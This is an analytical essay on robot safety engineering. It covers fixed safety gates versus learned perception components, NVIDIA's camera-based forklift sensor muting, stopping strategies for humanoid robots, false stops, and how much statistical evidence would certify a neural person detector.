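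For this to be safe, a verdict's age has to count from the moment the camera took the picture. If the clock starts only when the verdict arrives, a verdict that took 0.3 seconds seems newer than it is, and a person walks 48 centimetres in that time. The drift should also only increase the clearance. Otherwise, after a verdict of "person", the formula would slowly reduce the clearance from 1.0 to 0.86 metres although no new picture had shown that the person left.

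An engineer can check this part of the gate completely, because p lies between 0 and 1 and so the clearance lies between 0.3 and 1.0 metres, whatever the vision model outputs.

### Restricting a limit and lifting one

Whether that range is safe depends on how the 0.3 metres was chosen. If the robot can always stop within 0.3 metres, the vision model only adds protection against burns, and its worst mistake returns the robot to the ordinary limit. But if the robot needs 1.0 metre to stop, and engineers let the model reduce the required distance to 0.3 metres when it sees nobody, a mistake can injure someone, even though the formula is the same.

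Engineers can test any design with a learned part in front of a fixed gate by assuming that the learned part always gives its most permissive answer. If the gate still provides all the protection that the risk assessment requires, the learned part can only restrict the robot. If the gate doesn't, the learned part can lift a limit, and engineers have to treat it as part of the gate.

SafeGate passes this test if a complete fixed gate sits behind it, because the speed and separation limits would still apply even if SafeGate authorised every instruction. The detector that Huang and colleagues use does not pass on its own. If it never reported a person, the distance rule would never stop the robot, so the robot also needs a laser scanner or something similar.

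### NVIDIA's cameras and the forklift in the trailer

The most developed commercial example, NVIDIA's Halos, allows both. eWeek's *Nvidia’s New ‘Halos’ System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans* (June 2026) contrasts the system with factory robots that shut down whenever a person comes too close. In the part of Halos that NVIDIA calls outside-in safety, cameras around the building monitor the robot and the people near it, because the robot's own sensors cannot see through walls or past the load it is carrying.

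A camera image goes through four stages:

1. Neural networks detect people and vehicles, track them from camera to camera, and turn their movements into events, such as "a person has entered this area".
2. A monitor watches the same video for signs that a camera has become unreliable.
3. An event integrator combines reports from several cameras. NVIDIA's *Safety Event Integrator (SEI)* explains that it also ranks events by severity and passes on the health of each camera.
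4. A finite state machine, a program with a short list of states and rules, chooses the response.

The state machine can run on the safety island, the small separate processor on NVIDIA's chip. NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* also shows how to run it on the main processor, which gives up much of that separation.

One of the guide's two examples monitors the distance between a person and a humanoid robot. Beyond 2 metres the robot works normally, between 1 and 2 metres it slows down, and below 1 metre it makes an emergency stop. If several commands arrive within a tenth of a second, the most cautious one takes effect. No command switches off the robot's existing protections.

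The other example does. An autonomous forklift has to load a trailer, but its onboard safety sensors mistake the cargo and the trailer walls for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. The state machine can mute these sensors, which means that the forklift ignores their warnings for a while. It does so if

- the forklift is in the trailer,
- the number of people in the trailer is zero, and
- nobody is in the restricted area near the entrance.

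Three yes-or-no conditions have eight possible combinations, and only one of them mutes the sensors. A reader can verify this rule in less than a minute.

Factories have long muted light curtains (beams that stop a machine when interrupted) to let a pallet through. The new part here is that a neural network supplies the evidence that nobody is in danger.

### When the cameras miss someone

The table compares cameras that can only slow or stop the forklift with cameras that can also mute its sensors while it is in the trailer:

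| Person in danger? | Cameras report | Cameras can only restrict | Cameras can also mute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | A person | Forklift stops; own sensors on | Own sensors on |
| Yes | Nobody | Own sensors on | **Own sensors muted** |
| No | A person | False stop | Own sensors on; forklift crawls |
| No | Nobody | Own sensors on; forklift crawls | Own sensors muted; full speed |

The second row matters most. If the cameras can only restrict the forklift, its original protection still covers a person they miss. If they can also mute that protection, the same mistake removes it when the person needs it.

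Suppose, using invented numbers, that the forklift's own sensors miss a person once in 10,000 encounters and the cameras once in 1,000, independently of each other. If the cameras can only restrict the forklift, it misses a person only when both fail, which happens once in 10 million encounters. If the cameras can mute the sensors, a mistake by either is enough, so the forklift misses a person about once in 900 encounters, roughly eleven times as often as it would without cameras.

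The fourth row gives the reason for accepting this risk. A forklift that crawls through every trailer is of little use, and an owner might switch off its sensors permanently, which would be worse than muting them only when the camera system classifies the trailer as empty.

The way the program counts people adds another risk. According to NVIDIA, the count goes up by one when a person crosses a virtual line into the trailer and down by one when a person crosses it on the way out. A counting mistake is harder to correct than a mistake about the restricted area, because each crossing happens only once, while the software checks the restricted area in frame after frame and can correct a mistake in the next one.

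Suppose a worker walks through the restricted area and into the trailer, and the cameras miss the crossing. The forklift's sensors are on while the worker is in the restricted area. Once the worker is inside the trailer, the area is clear and the count is still zero, so the state machine follows its verified rule and mutes the sensors. The same thing happens if two people walk in side by side, the software counts one, and one of them leaves.

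### NVIDIA's safeguards

NVIDIA's main answer is the monitor, which reports when the neural network may be working with images unlike its training data, such as when a light goes out or steam covers a lens. The state machine then turns the forklift's own sensors back on.

NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* describes a monitor that records, during installation, what a healthy image from each camera looks like, including its brightness, contrast, sharpness and colour. Later it compares the live video with this record, and it also detects when the video stops or arrives damaged. After a restart, it treats every camera as unreliable until that camera has delivered an unbroken run of good frames. This is a sensible default, because the system should not be able to mute anything until its cameras have been shown to work.

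But the monitor checks the image, not the detector's output. A worker who crouches behind a pallet in a bright, sharp image changes none of these measurements, so the monitor reports nothing if the detector misses the worker. The monitor also waits until a problem has lasted for some time, so that a brief glitch does not switch the sensors back and forth. The state machine may still rely on the bad image during that wait.

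The integrator's filters have a similar drawback. According to NVIDIA, the integrator forwards only events that reach a high confidence threshold and discards those that arrive too late. This prevents the robot from reacting to noise. When the sensors are muted, though, the filter may drop the event that signals a person has walked in. A safer filter would require high confidence to mute the sensors but unmute them even for a low-confidence or late event. NVIDIA lets developers change this logic.

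Faults in the software get a stricter response. If the state machine loses contact with the rest of the system or its information becomes too old, it turns the forklift's sensors back on and keeps them on until it receives a request for release. It rejects the request while any fault remains. In the example gate, a person has to press the reset, but NVIDIA's sample program for the forklift's side also sends one request automatically after it starts, so a restart can clear an old fault without anyone looking at the forklift.

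TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, has inspected the safety concept of the trailer example. The inspection covers the design and does not certify a finished forklift. The software is an early release, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* warn that some features "should not be used in production". NVIDIA nevertheless claims in its launch article that safety and productivity "are no longer in tension". It gives no figures there for the time saved or for how often the cameras miss a person, and without the miss rate nobody can tell whether the muting is safe.

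A designer could reduce the dependence on that figure by putting a light curtain across the trailer's entrance. It would detect anyone who follows the forklift in, whether or not the system recognises them as a person. Muting would then require a clear report from the cameras and that nothing had broken the curtain since someone last confirmed the trailer was empty. The forklift would break the curtain each time it drove through, so the gate would need a rule for that, and someone could still slip in beside the forklift.

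## Whether fixed limits and a fixed stop are enough

NVIDIA's forklift, like most of the designs described so far, has a short list of rules close to the motors that can always stop the machine. This protects people only if simple rules are enough to distinguish dangerous motions from safe ones and if a stopped robot is less dangerous than a moving one, and engineers disagree about both conditions.

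### Can a small gate judge a large controller?

In 2026 Copper Robotics, which makes software for running robots, argued that a small checker able to judge whether a task was being done properly could do the task itself. Robot makers use large networks because nobody has managed to write a small program that can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. If a gate with five yes-or-no inputs could judge whether the network was tidying properly, it would contain the knowledge that the small program lacked, and nobody would need the network. The gate doesn't contain that knowledge, so on this view its approval is weak evidence that the network is tidying properly.

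The usual reply is that the gate has an easier job, because it only checks a proposed motion against a limit. Solving a sudoku can take an hour, but verifying a finished grid takes 27 simple checks, one for each row, column and box. In the same way, a task controller may need millions of pixels to choose the elbow's next speed, while the gate needs one comparison to find that 1.4 radians per second is over the limit of 1. Similarly, the system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot was able to do so even though it could not have flown his training mission.

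The reply is right about speed, force and position. But 27 checks are enough for a sudoku only because they fully define a correct solution, and nobody has such a definition of a safe motion.

Suppose the example arm hands someone a kitchen knife at 0.2 m/s, pushing with at most 10 newtons. It can offer the handle or, by turning its wrist, the blade. Both motions stay within every limit on speed, force and position. At 10 newtons, a handle pressing on a square centimetre of the person's palm exerts a pressure of 0.1 newtons per square millimetre. A centimetre of blade with an edge 0.02 millimetres wide exerts 50, which is 500 times as much. A force sensor in the wrist gives the same reading in both cases.

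An engineer could write a rule against this in one line, but detecting the facts that the rule needs is hard. Hot drinks raise the same problem. Electronics For You points out that carrying hot liquid to a table is normal but carrying it near someone's hand can be hazardous.

| Hazard | A rule that would prevent it | What the gate would have to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Driving down a staircase | The floor ahead must be level | A drop, which a simple distance sensor can measure |
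| Spilling a hot drink on a hand | Keep hot objects away from hands | Heat, which a thermal sensor can measure, and hands |
| Handing over a knife blade first | The blade must point away from people | A knife, its blade and the people nearby |
| Putting a plastic bag in a crib | Nothing that could choke or smother a baby goes in the crib | What each object is and what a baby could do with it |

Copper Robotics' argument fails for the staircase, because a cheap sensor and one comparison can prevent the fall with no information about the robot's task. The argument is nearly right for the crib, because a gate that could predict what a baby could do with any household object would need much of the knowledge that makes the task controller large.

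### A staircase with no obstacle in the way

Even when a rule is easy, someone still has to think of it. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate for two cooperating robots, a four-legged one with a camera and a small car without one. A vision-language model describes the camera image, and ordinary software turns the description into a map of obstacles and a corridor of floor the robots may use. In the tests, a planner proposed nine short curved paths 30 times a second. For each path, the gate calculated everywhere the robot could be during the next 1.5 seconds. It rejected the path if that region touched an obstacle, left the corridor or overlapped the other robot's region.

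In one test, the camera robot faced a staircase leading down. Nothing stood in its way, so the obstacle check passed in all 361 cycles. The corridor rule rejected the motion in every cycle, along with all 3,249 proposed paths. A gate that checked only for obstacles would have approved forward motion towards the stairs every time.

The 361 cycles come from 12 seconds at one staircase, so they are closer to one trial than to 361. The researchers also inferred from the logs what a gate without the corridor rule would have done, rather than running one. Still, the result is a clear example of a missing rule, because the obstacle check worked perfectly and further verification would not have made it detect the stairs.

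Both sides can use this result. The corridor rule is itself fixed, and a sensor pointing at the floor could enforce a version of it without a vision model, as one does in many robot vacuum cleaners. But this robot's corridor came from a vision-language model. If the model had described the stairs as floor, the rule would have let the robot go ahead.

### Amazon's case against listing faults in advance

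Gianpiero Negri, who heads a robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, makes a broader objection in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026). He writes that the classical standards assume designers can specify a machine's behaviour in full, list its faults and validate it once. He argues that none of these assumptions holds for a fleet of more than a million robots that rely on machine learning.

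His example is a warehouse robot that carries goods among workers at up to 2 m/s. He analyses it with STPA, a method that looks for commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation, whether or not any part has failed. Several of his scenarios involve no broken part:

- A second robot drives past and blocks the laser scanner's view for 67 milliseconds, and a person steps into the blind spot.
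- The colour of the lighting shifts, and over three months the accuracy of the perception network falls from 98.2% to 91.7%.
- The warehouse runs 50 robots on a system designed for 20, and the delay before a robot reacts rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds.

At 2 m/s, the extra delay in the last scenario lets the robot travel another 32 centimetres before it starts to brake.

Negri is right that nobody can list everything that may happen around a robot, but engineers can still list everything the gate itself can do, and supporters of fixed gates promise only that. A gate with its own laser scanner and processor would also avoid two of these scenarios, because its reaction time does not depend on fleet size and the scanner does not need the warehouse lights. But the passing robot would block that scanner's view too, and a designer who had not thought of blind spots would have left no margin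 for them.

Negri proposes a runtime supervisor, a layer above the robot's navigation software. One part monitors for unfamiliar inputs, gradual loss of accuracy, delays and failing sensors. A second predicts risks a short way ahead. A third chooses a response, which may be a change of mode, a lower speed or an emergency stop. The robot in his example starts with only two settings, normal operation and emergency stop.

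The design uses ordinary fixed speed limits of 1.0 m/s within 2 metres of a person and 0.5 m/s within 1 metre. Amazon's disagreement with the supporters of fixed gates is therefore smaller than it first appears, and is mostly about how the robot detects that it should slow down.

In March 2026 the supervisor was still in development, and Amazon had not scheduled its first trial, a planned 30-day run with ten robots. One target is to detect at least 98% of hazards in 50,000 test scenarios, which would allow 1,000 misses. Another is that fewer than 2% of interventions create a new hazard. These targets are reasonable for an extra layer but would be far too weak for the last protection before the motors.

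### Does the list of missing rules ever end?

The argument about simple gates would be easier to settle if engineers measured how often a new kind of hazard turns up. People who did not write the gate's rules could record every dangerous motion and near miss across many workplaces or homes, and sort the records by kind. The Good–Turing estimate, a formula from statistics, then gives the chance that the next hazard will be of a kind nobody has recorded:

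chance of a new kind ≈ kinds recorded exactly once ÷ all hazards recorded

If 200 records include 30 kinds of hazard that came up only once, the chance that the next hazard will be a new kind is about 15%. In a factory cell with one arm and one product, this figure would probably fall close to zero as the records grew. Engineers could then write a rule for each kind, provided a dependable sensor could measure what the rule needs. If the figure stayed near 15% in homes even as researchers added more of them, new kinds of hazard would keep appearing that no fixed rule covered. Researchers could run a learned gate on the same records to see how many of the remaining hazards it catches. A gate that missed most of them wouldn't solve the problem either.

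### When cutting the power is the hazard

An arm bolted to the floor stays put when its brakes close, but a two-legged robot stands only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If the motors lose power, its knees and ankles give way. Brakes in every joint would not keep it from falling in mid-step, because its weight may already be ahead of the foot it stands on, and it would then topple even with its joints locked.

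When a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall falls over from upright, its top hits the floor at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7), or about 7 m/s. A limp robot crumples and will usually land more slowly, but even half that speed is more than three times the example arm's limit.

Machine safety standards assume that a machine without power is safe, which is false for a walking robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the fail-passive gap. To find out where certification fails, the Siemens researchers put a small humanoid, the Unitree G1, in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell and surrounded it with conventional safety equipment. If someone breaks the light curtain on the open side or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends the robot a stop message by radio.

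A Siemens reference design for the emergency stop of an ordinary machine provides a comparison. The parts that detect the button press and command the stop together fail dangerously about 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour, or once in roughly 19,000 years of continuous use. A pair of contactors, which are heavy switches, then cuts the motor's power, and engineers have good failure data for those too.

The humanoid cannot use contactors. The last link in its stop chain is its own balance software, and the program that receives the stop message runs on an onboard computer without a safety rating. Nobody has a failure rate for this link, so the whole chain has no performance level. If the robot fell in one stop out of 100, it would still fall that often with a perfect light curtain and radio link.

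When the G1 stops, it stands still and keeps balancing. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this to a category 1 stop, but it is closer to category 2 because the robot needs power to balance until someone arrives.

A stop command may also arrive while the robot is on one foot, and it then has to put the other foot down before it can stop. Suppose a robot walking at 1 m/s needs 0.4 seconds to finish its step. In that time it moves up to 40 centimetres, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 64 centimetres, so the gate must react when the person is about a metre farther away.

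### Loads, trapped people and traffic

Robots that cannot fall over may still stop in a bad place. The University of York's *Handling change during operation* describes experiments from the RECOLL project, in which the most dangerous kind of error froze the robot or its operator until someone reset the whole cell. This error could leave the robot holding a load where a person might be. Most of the unexpected dangerous conditions arose while the robot was working by itself, when nobody had planned for a person to be involved.

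Whether a robot drops its load when it stops depends on the gripper. A suction gripper may drop the load when the pump loses power. A gripper that locks shut keeps hold of it. This is better for a box but worse for a pan of hot oil, because someone then has to take the pan from the stopped robot.

A fixed stop also works badly when the arm has pinned someone's hand against a table. The brakes that make power off a dependable state for the example arm also keep the hand trapped until somebody releases the brakes. Backing the arm away by a few centimetres would free the hand, but the gate would need to detect which direction is away from the hand and whether anyone is standing there, and the example gate measures neither.

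In traffic, stopping does not remove the danger from other vehicles. A delivery robot that stops halfway across a road can still be hit by a truck. Driverless cars that stop when they are uncertain have blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews. Schrick, Hinckeldeyn and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A microservice based control architecture for mobile robots in safety-critical applications* that emergency braking alone is not enough for robots in public spaces.

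### Other ways to end a motion

One alternative is a small set of exit states, the conditions in which engineers allow the robot to end an interrupted action. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends approving these in advance because stopping a physical action midway can create new risks. Industrial control standards already define some exit states, and Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to check which situations they cover.

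Adapting the example gate for a humanoid shows what a menu adds. The gate gets two more states, "lowering the load" and "sitting down", and three more yes-or-no inputs, which record whether the robot is holding something, has both feet on the floor and has room to sit. Six states and eight inputs give 6 × 2⁸ = 1,536 rows, twelve times as many as before.

A computer can still check 1,536 rows almost instantly, so the size of the table is a minor problem. The harder problem is that sitting down is a skill the robot can fail at, whereas powering off relies on brakes and gravity. Engineers have to verify sitting down separately, give it a time limit and decide what the gate does if the robot gets stuck halfway.

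| Response | What has to keep working | What engineers must verify besides the table |
|---|---|---|
| Power off | The brakes | That the machine is stable without power |
| Menu of exit states | Whatever the chosen exit needs | The rule that picks an exit, and every exit on the menu |
| Controlled descent | Motors, sensors and balance software until the robot is down | From which positions the robot can get down, and that nobody is underneath |
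| Stored stopping manoeuvre | The same, plus a fresh check before each step | That the stored manoeuvre works from wherever the robot now is |

A controlled descent has a large advantage over standing still, because a robot that is sitting or kneeling in a stable position can lose power without falling far. The robot depends on its balance software for perhaps a few seconds during the descent, rather than for the whole time it would stand waiting for someone to come.

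For an arm, a computed gate can check the stored manoeuvre with geometry, but a humanoid's feet keep making and breaking contact with the floor, which makes an exact calculation impractical. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead use simulations to estimate, for each state of the robot, the probability that it reaches a stable stance within a set time without falling, hitting anything it shouldn't or exceeding a joint limit.

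The researchers load states recorded on the real robot into a simulator, trigger the stop from each one and record whether it succeeds. They train a neural network on the results, and it estimates the probability that a stop will succeed while the robot works. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot stops at once, before it reaches a state where the stop would fail. Stops succeed from most states, so the researchers concentrate their simulations on the states where the network makes the largest errors. They have also run the network on a physical G1.

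This is probably the most practical way to use a stored stop on a humanoid, but it puts a learned component inside the gate. If the network wrongly rates a state as stoppable, the robot may fall when someone presses the button. The threshold is also a compromise, because at 0.9 the gate accepts states from which one stop in ten fails, and at 0.999 it may interrupt the robot constantly. The training covers one known task in one known environment, so a new job would need new simulations. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this network, describe its output as a probability, not a guarantee that anyone could certify.

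Where the job allows it, a designer can avoid most of this trouble by putting the robot on a wide base with wheels.

### How one humanoid maker stops its robot

Agility Robotics, an American company, makes Digit, a two-legged robot for warehouses and factories. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot. This created a new hazard, because Digit fell over when communication failed.

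The next step was to put the safety controller on the robot. In 2025 Agility Robotics announced one for functions at performance level d (PL d), along with a category 1 stop. Its robot Digit also makes this stop if it loses communication. The company still did not consider these measures enough to protect people nearby, so its robots have worked behind barriers.

Digit 5, which Agility introduced in September 2026, is meant to work without an enclosure. Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a warehouse cannot put a plexiglass enclosure around each of 150 robots. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that the robot can move out of the way, stop or lower itself into a seated position, depending on what kind of human presence it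 detects.

Sitting down addresses the risk of a fall, but the choice of response depends on detecting people, which Digit 5 does with AI algorithms running on NVIDIA's IGX Thor. If the detector misses someone, their presence won't make the robot sit. According to the Claims Journal article, legged humanoids are also less predictable near people than similar wheeled robots, and a bigger safety risk.

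### Where ISO 25785-1 stands

No published international standard yet defines a safe stop for a balancing robot that moves around an industrial site. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance, the one for industrial robots leaves out the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots leaves out industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In mid-2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. The committee still has to agree on the text before ISO's wider membership comments and votes on it. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), the work began in July 2025 and should take three years, which suggests publication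 around mid-2028. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, reports that the group wants to define safe outcomes and leave the technical means to manufacturers.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover humanoids in homes. A second part, on installing these robots, is to follow. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (December 2026) still described the standards for humanoids as under development and cited a Counterpoint Research projection that makers would ship more than 50,000 humanoids that year. Most of those robots will therefore have been working for well over a year before the standard for stopping them exists.

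### False stops and the people who switch gates off

Negri counts a needless stop as an unsafe command. In his analysis, the only direct loss is downtime, but needless stops also change how people treat the gate.

Researchers rarely measure false stops, partly because someone has to decide afterwards whether each stop was necessary. When Dwedar and colleagues sent their robots through an office with a clear path, the gate withheld motion in 43.6% of cycles. Some of those refusals may have been right, for example if the proposed paths left the corridor. But the software rated the robot's situation as safe in 92.2% of cycles, so the gate must have withheld motion despite a safe rating in at least 35.8% of cycles. Gates that check written instructions also block safe work. RoboGuard rejected about a quarter of the safe commands in Obi and colleagues' tests. Either rate would annoy an owner,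 but the two measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the gates.

Even a tiny error rate adds up when a gate checks often. At 30 checks a second, an eight-hour shift has 864,000 checks. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the robot stops needlessly almost once per shift. If a real danger comes up once in 20 shifts, workers see about 17 false stops for every real one.

The evidence about what people do next comes from individual cases, such as the F-16 pilot's warning about false pull-ups and the Therac-25 operator who pressed the key to continue. Neither shows how often robot owners bypass their gates.

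That rate could matter more than how well the gate detects hazards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one gate misses 1 in 10,000 hazards but stops the robot so often that its owner switches it off 5% of the time. Another misses 1 in 1,000 but is off only 0.1% of the time. If hazards are equally likely whether the gate is on or off, the first leaves people unprotected in about 5% of dangerous moments and the second in about 0.2%. The second is therefore about 25 times safer in use, even though it misses ten times as many hazards while on.

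### How to test a stop

Gill-Lakhowal suggests withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random points and comparing what it does with the approved exit plan. The same test would help show whether a plain stop is enough. Engineers could trigger a stop at random moments during real work, including mid-step and with a load in the gripper, and record every fall, dropped object and trapped test dummy. They would then repeat the test with each exit state. Simulations like those of Sun and colleagues can cover thousands of states with little effort, but engineers have to confirm the results on the physical robot. If a robot made 300 stops at random moments without falling, engineers could be 95% confident that it falls in fewer than 1% of such stops.

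Stopping the robot at random moments is probably too easy a test, though, because real stops tend to follow a stumble, a shove or a lost connection, when the robot is already in trouble. The test should include those cases as well. It should also include failures of the balance software, when the robot may be unable to sit down and cutting the power may be the only option.

False stops need a longer test on robots in ordinary use. The gate would log every stop and every bypass, and people with no stake in the product would judge from video whether each stop was necessary. If bypasses became more common at sites with more false stops, the data would give designers a reason to accept a less cautious gate. If owners left their gates on despite false stops, those stops would only waste time, and a gate that stops too often would be the safer choice wherever stopping itself is safe.

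## How much evidence a learned gate would need

The example gate stops the arm when a person is too near, but only if a sensor has detected the person. Factories have used safety sensors for this job for decades. The established ones detect that something is in the zone but not whether it is a person, so the gate stops the arm for a cart as well as for a worker.

The most common is the safety laser scanner, which sweeps a beam through a flat plane, often at about shin height, and times the returning light. Someone leaning over the plane can put a hand near the robot without interrupting the beam. Fog, rain and snow also interfere with the light, and TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use* describes the first scanner to pass an assessment for outdoor use.

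Radar works through dust and smoke. TÜV Italia's *EC type-examination certificate for safety components* (2021), valid until March 2026, covers an Inxpect radar that detects movement. According to the reseller fortop, newer Inxpect models can detect a person who is moving only by breathing. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) covers Sonair's ADAR, an ultrasonic sensor that uses echoes to monitor a three-dimensional space. A time-of-flight camera also monitors a three-dimensional space, by measuring a distance for every pixel. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* describes one from the sensor maker SICK.

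A learned detector instead classifies what a camera image shows, so the robot can keep working when a cart goes by. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for a robot arm in a production hall. Three ceiling cameras cover the area, and the arm is meant to stop for people but not for driverless vehicles.

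Kurzidem and colleagues tested their detector on 2,520 images chosen to be difficult. It missed 1,897 of the 7,532 appearances of people in the images, or about one in four. It tended to fail when a box hid part of the person, when someone crouched to tie a shoe, and when clothing such as a fire protection suit changed the person's outline. They attribute the failures with poses such as crouching to the public training data, in which most people stand or walk upright.

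| Sensor | What it detects | Certified level | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | Anything in one flat plane | Typically PL d | A hand or load above or below the plane |
| Inxpect radar | Movement | PL d | Someone behind a metal object |
| ADAR | Echoes from objects above a stated size | PL d | Smaller or hidden objects |
| SICK camera | Distance at each pixel | PL c | Anything behind another object |
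| Learned detector | Image patterns that resemble people | SIL 1 for one product | Unfamiliar poses, clothing and partial views |

The product in the last row is NeuraSafe, a camera from the Czech company Invanta. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced a SIL 1 certificate under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508, and called the product the first camera sensor of its kind to get one. The Czech trade weekly Technický týdeník reports that the certificate comes from TÜV, and that the system can slow a robot when someone enters an outer zone and stop it when they enter an inner one. The main safety functions of most industrial robots need PL d or SIL 2, so SIL 1 is too low for them. The announcement gives no figure for how often the camera misses a person.

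A German assessment of a table saw shows why certifiers hesitate to accept learned safety components. The saw uses a camera and a neural network to detect hands near the blade, and when it detects one, the blade drops below the table within a fraction of a second. IFA (2024), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, tested it with different skin colours, dirt, tattoos, lighting and hand positions. It passed only as an assistance system, and the ordinary blade guard has to stay on the saw. To approve it as a protective device, IFA would have needed proof that it recognises all hands in every work situation, which IFA says is impossible for a learned system.

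### Three million hours without a failure

If nobody can prove that a detector always works, engineers can try to show that it rarely fails. Suppose dangerous misses occur at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in t hours is

e^(−rt)

After 3/r hours, this chance is e⁻³, or about 5%. So if a test of that length produces no dangerous miss, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below r.

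| Rate to rule out, per hour | Hours without a failure | Time for 1,000 robots, running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34 years |

The upper limit for PL d is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Robots that work a 40-hour week would take about 17 months to accumulate the required 3 million hours, instead of 125 days. If the detector fails once, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

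In most of those hours, nobody is near the robot, so the detector has nothing to miss. Engineers can save time by staging approaches. If people normally approach a robot ten times an hour, one miss per million hours is one miss in 10 million approaches, and ruling out a higher rate takes 30 million approaches without a miss. A test rig that staged an approach every ten seconds would need nine and a half years, and 20 rigs would need about six months. But the engineers have to choose which approaches to stage, and they may leave out the situations in which the detector fails.

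The calculation also makes four assumptions, all of which are doubtful for a learned detector.

Using logged hours as evidence assumes that conditions stay constant. In Negri's warehouse example, a change in the lighting more than quadrupled a perception network's error rate in three months. Hours logged before the change would have been little evidence of the network's reliability afterwards.

The trials also have to be independent. A thousand robots in one warehouse keep encountering the same workers in the same vests, so a million approaches may involve only a few hundred people. If none of them wears a fire protection suit, more hours in that warehouse will not show whether the detector recognises someone who does.

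Engineers also have to notice every failure, which is hard because most people the detector misses will walk away unharmed, and its log will record an empty zone. If engineers notice only one miss in ten, they need a test ten times as long to support the same claim. A second sensor can help by recording approaches that the detector missed.

The last assumption is that nobody changes the software. In 2026 Woodworking Network reported that the maker of the table saw had expanded the system's AI database to reduce unnecessary stops. The change is sensible, but the earlier hours were recorded with a different version of the detector from the one now in use. A company that retrains its detector every month would never complete a 125-day test of a single version.

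Product tests are far shorter. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) applies to cameras that warn the drivers of construction machines. The test person stands or kneels in at least 30 positions, with and without high-visibility clothing, and in ten of those positions an object hides about a third of the body. The system must detect the person every time, in 60 to about 150 trials depending on how many poses the tester tries. By the same rule of three, a perfect score shows only that the miss rate is below 2% to 5%, even if the trials are independent. This is reasonable for a system that warns a driver who is also watching, but far from sufficient for a robot's last protection.

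### Hardware faults and missed people

Supporters of learned gates can object that nobody asks other sensors to pass such a test. ADAR's certificate gives a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. It puts the sensor's component failures at about 3,345 per billion hours. Of these, 2,801 are dangerous but the sensor's self-tests detect them, and 150 are dangerous and go undetected, which gives the certified rate. That rate doesn't include the chance that a fully working sensor overlooks someone.

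Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024) explain in *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* that the standards treat this as a design error, or systematic fault. On this view, comparing a neural network's miss rate with 10⁻⁷ per hour confuses two different things, and holds the network to a test that was never applied to the ultrasonic sensor.

Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of TÜV Rheinland, take the opposite view in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They argue that a machine-learning model is a statistical model, like a line fitted to points on a graph, so it will be wrong with some probability however carefully people build it. They conclude that engineers should count its errors toward the limit on random failures. If a safety function may fail 10⁻⁶ times per hour and the hardware accounts for 4 × 10⁻⁷, the model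 may account for the remaining 6 × 10⁻⁷.

Braband and Schäbe also considered relying on experience in use. They put the requirement at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, which they concluded would be hard to accumulate. Assessors would therefore have to analyse the model itself. That was easy in their worked example, which sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single number, but nobody can do this for a network that reads camera images.

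Both sides are partly right. A frozen detector that always misses people in fire protection suits has a systematic fault. But people in such suits arrive at unpredictable times. If one approach in 10,000 involves a suit, the fault makes the robot miss one approach in 10,000. That miss rate is real and matters for safety, even though the fault is systematic.

This rate depends on the site as well as the detector. In a workshop where everybody wears the suit, the same detector would miss nearly everyone. A relay's failure rate also depends on heat and use, but the manufacturer can state limits for those and print one number on the data sheet. To do the same for a people detector, the manufacturer would have to specify who will walk past it, and in what clothes and poses.

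The established sensors have an advantage here because engineers can test them against a known worst case, while nobody knows the worst case for a neural network that detects people. The standard for laser scanners uses a black test piece that reflects only about 1.8% of the light, since clothing is rarely darker than that. If a scanner detects the test piece at full range, it will almost certainly detect a leg in ordinary trousers.

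This is a better reason than the failure rates in the standards for demanding more evidence for a learned detector. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the IET, a British engineering institution, similarly describes a gap between how people build AI and what conventional good practice requires, and says other kinds of safety argument have to fill it. The saw's certification treated the two questions separately. According to its maker, Altendorf Group, the conditions included both PL c and an appropriate reliability in detecting hands.

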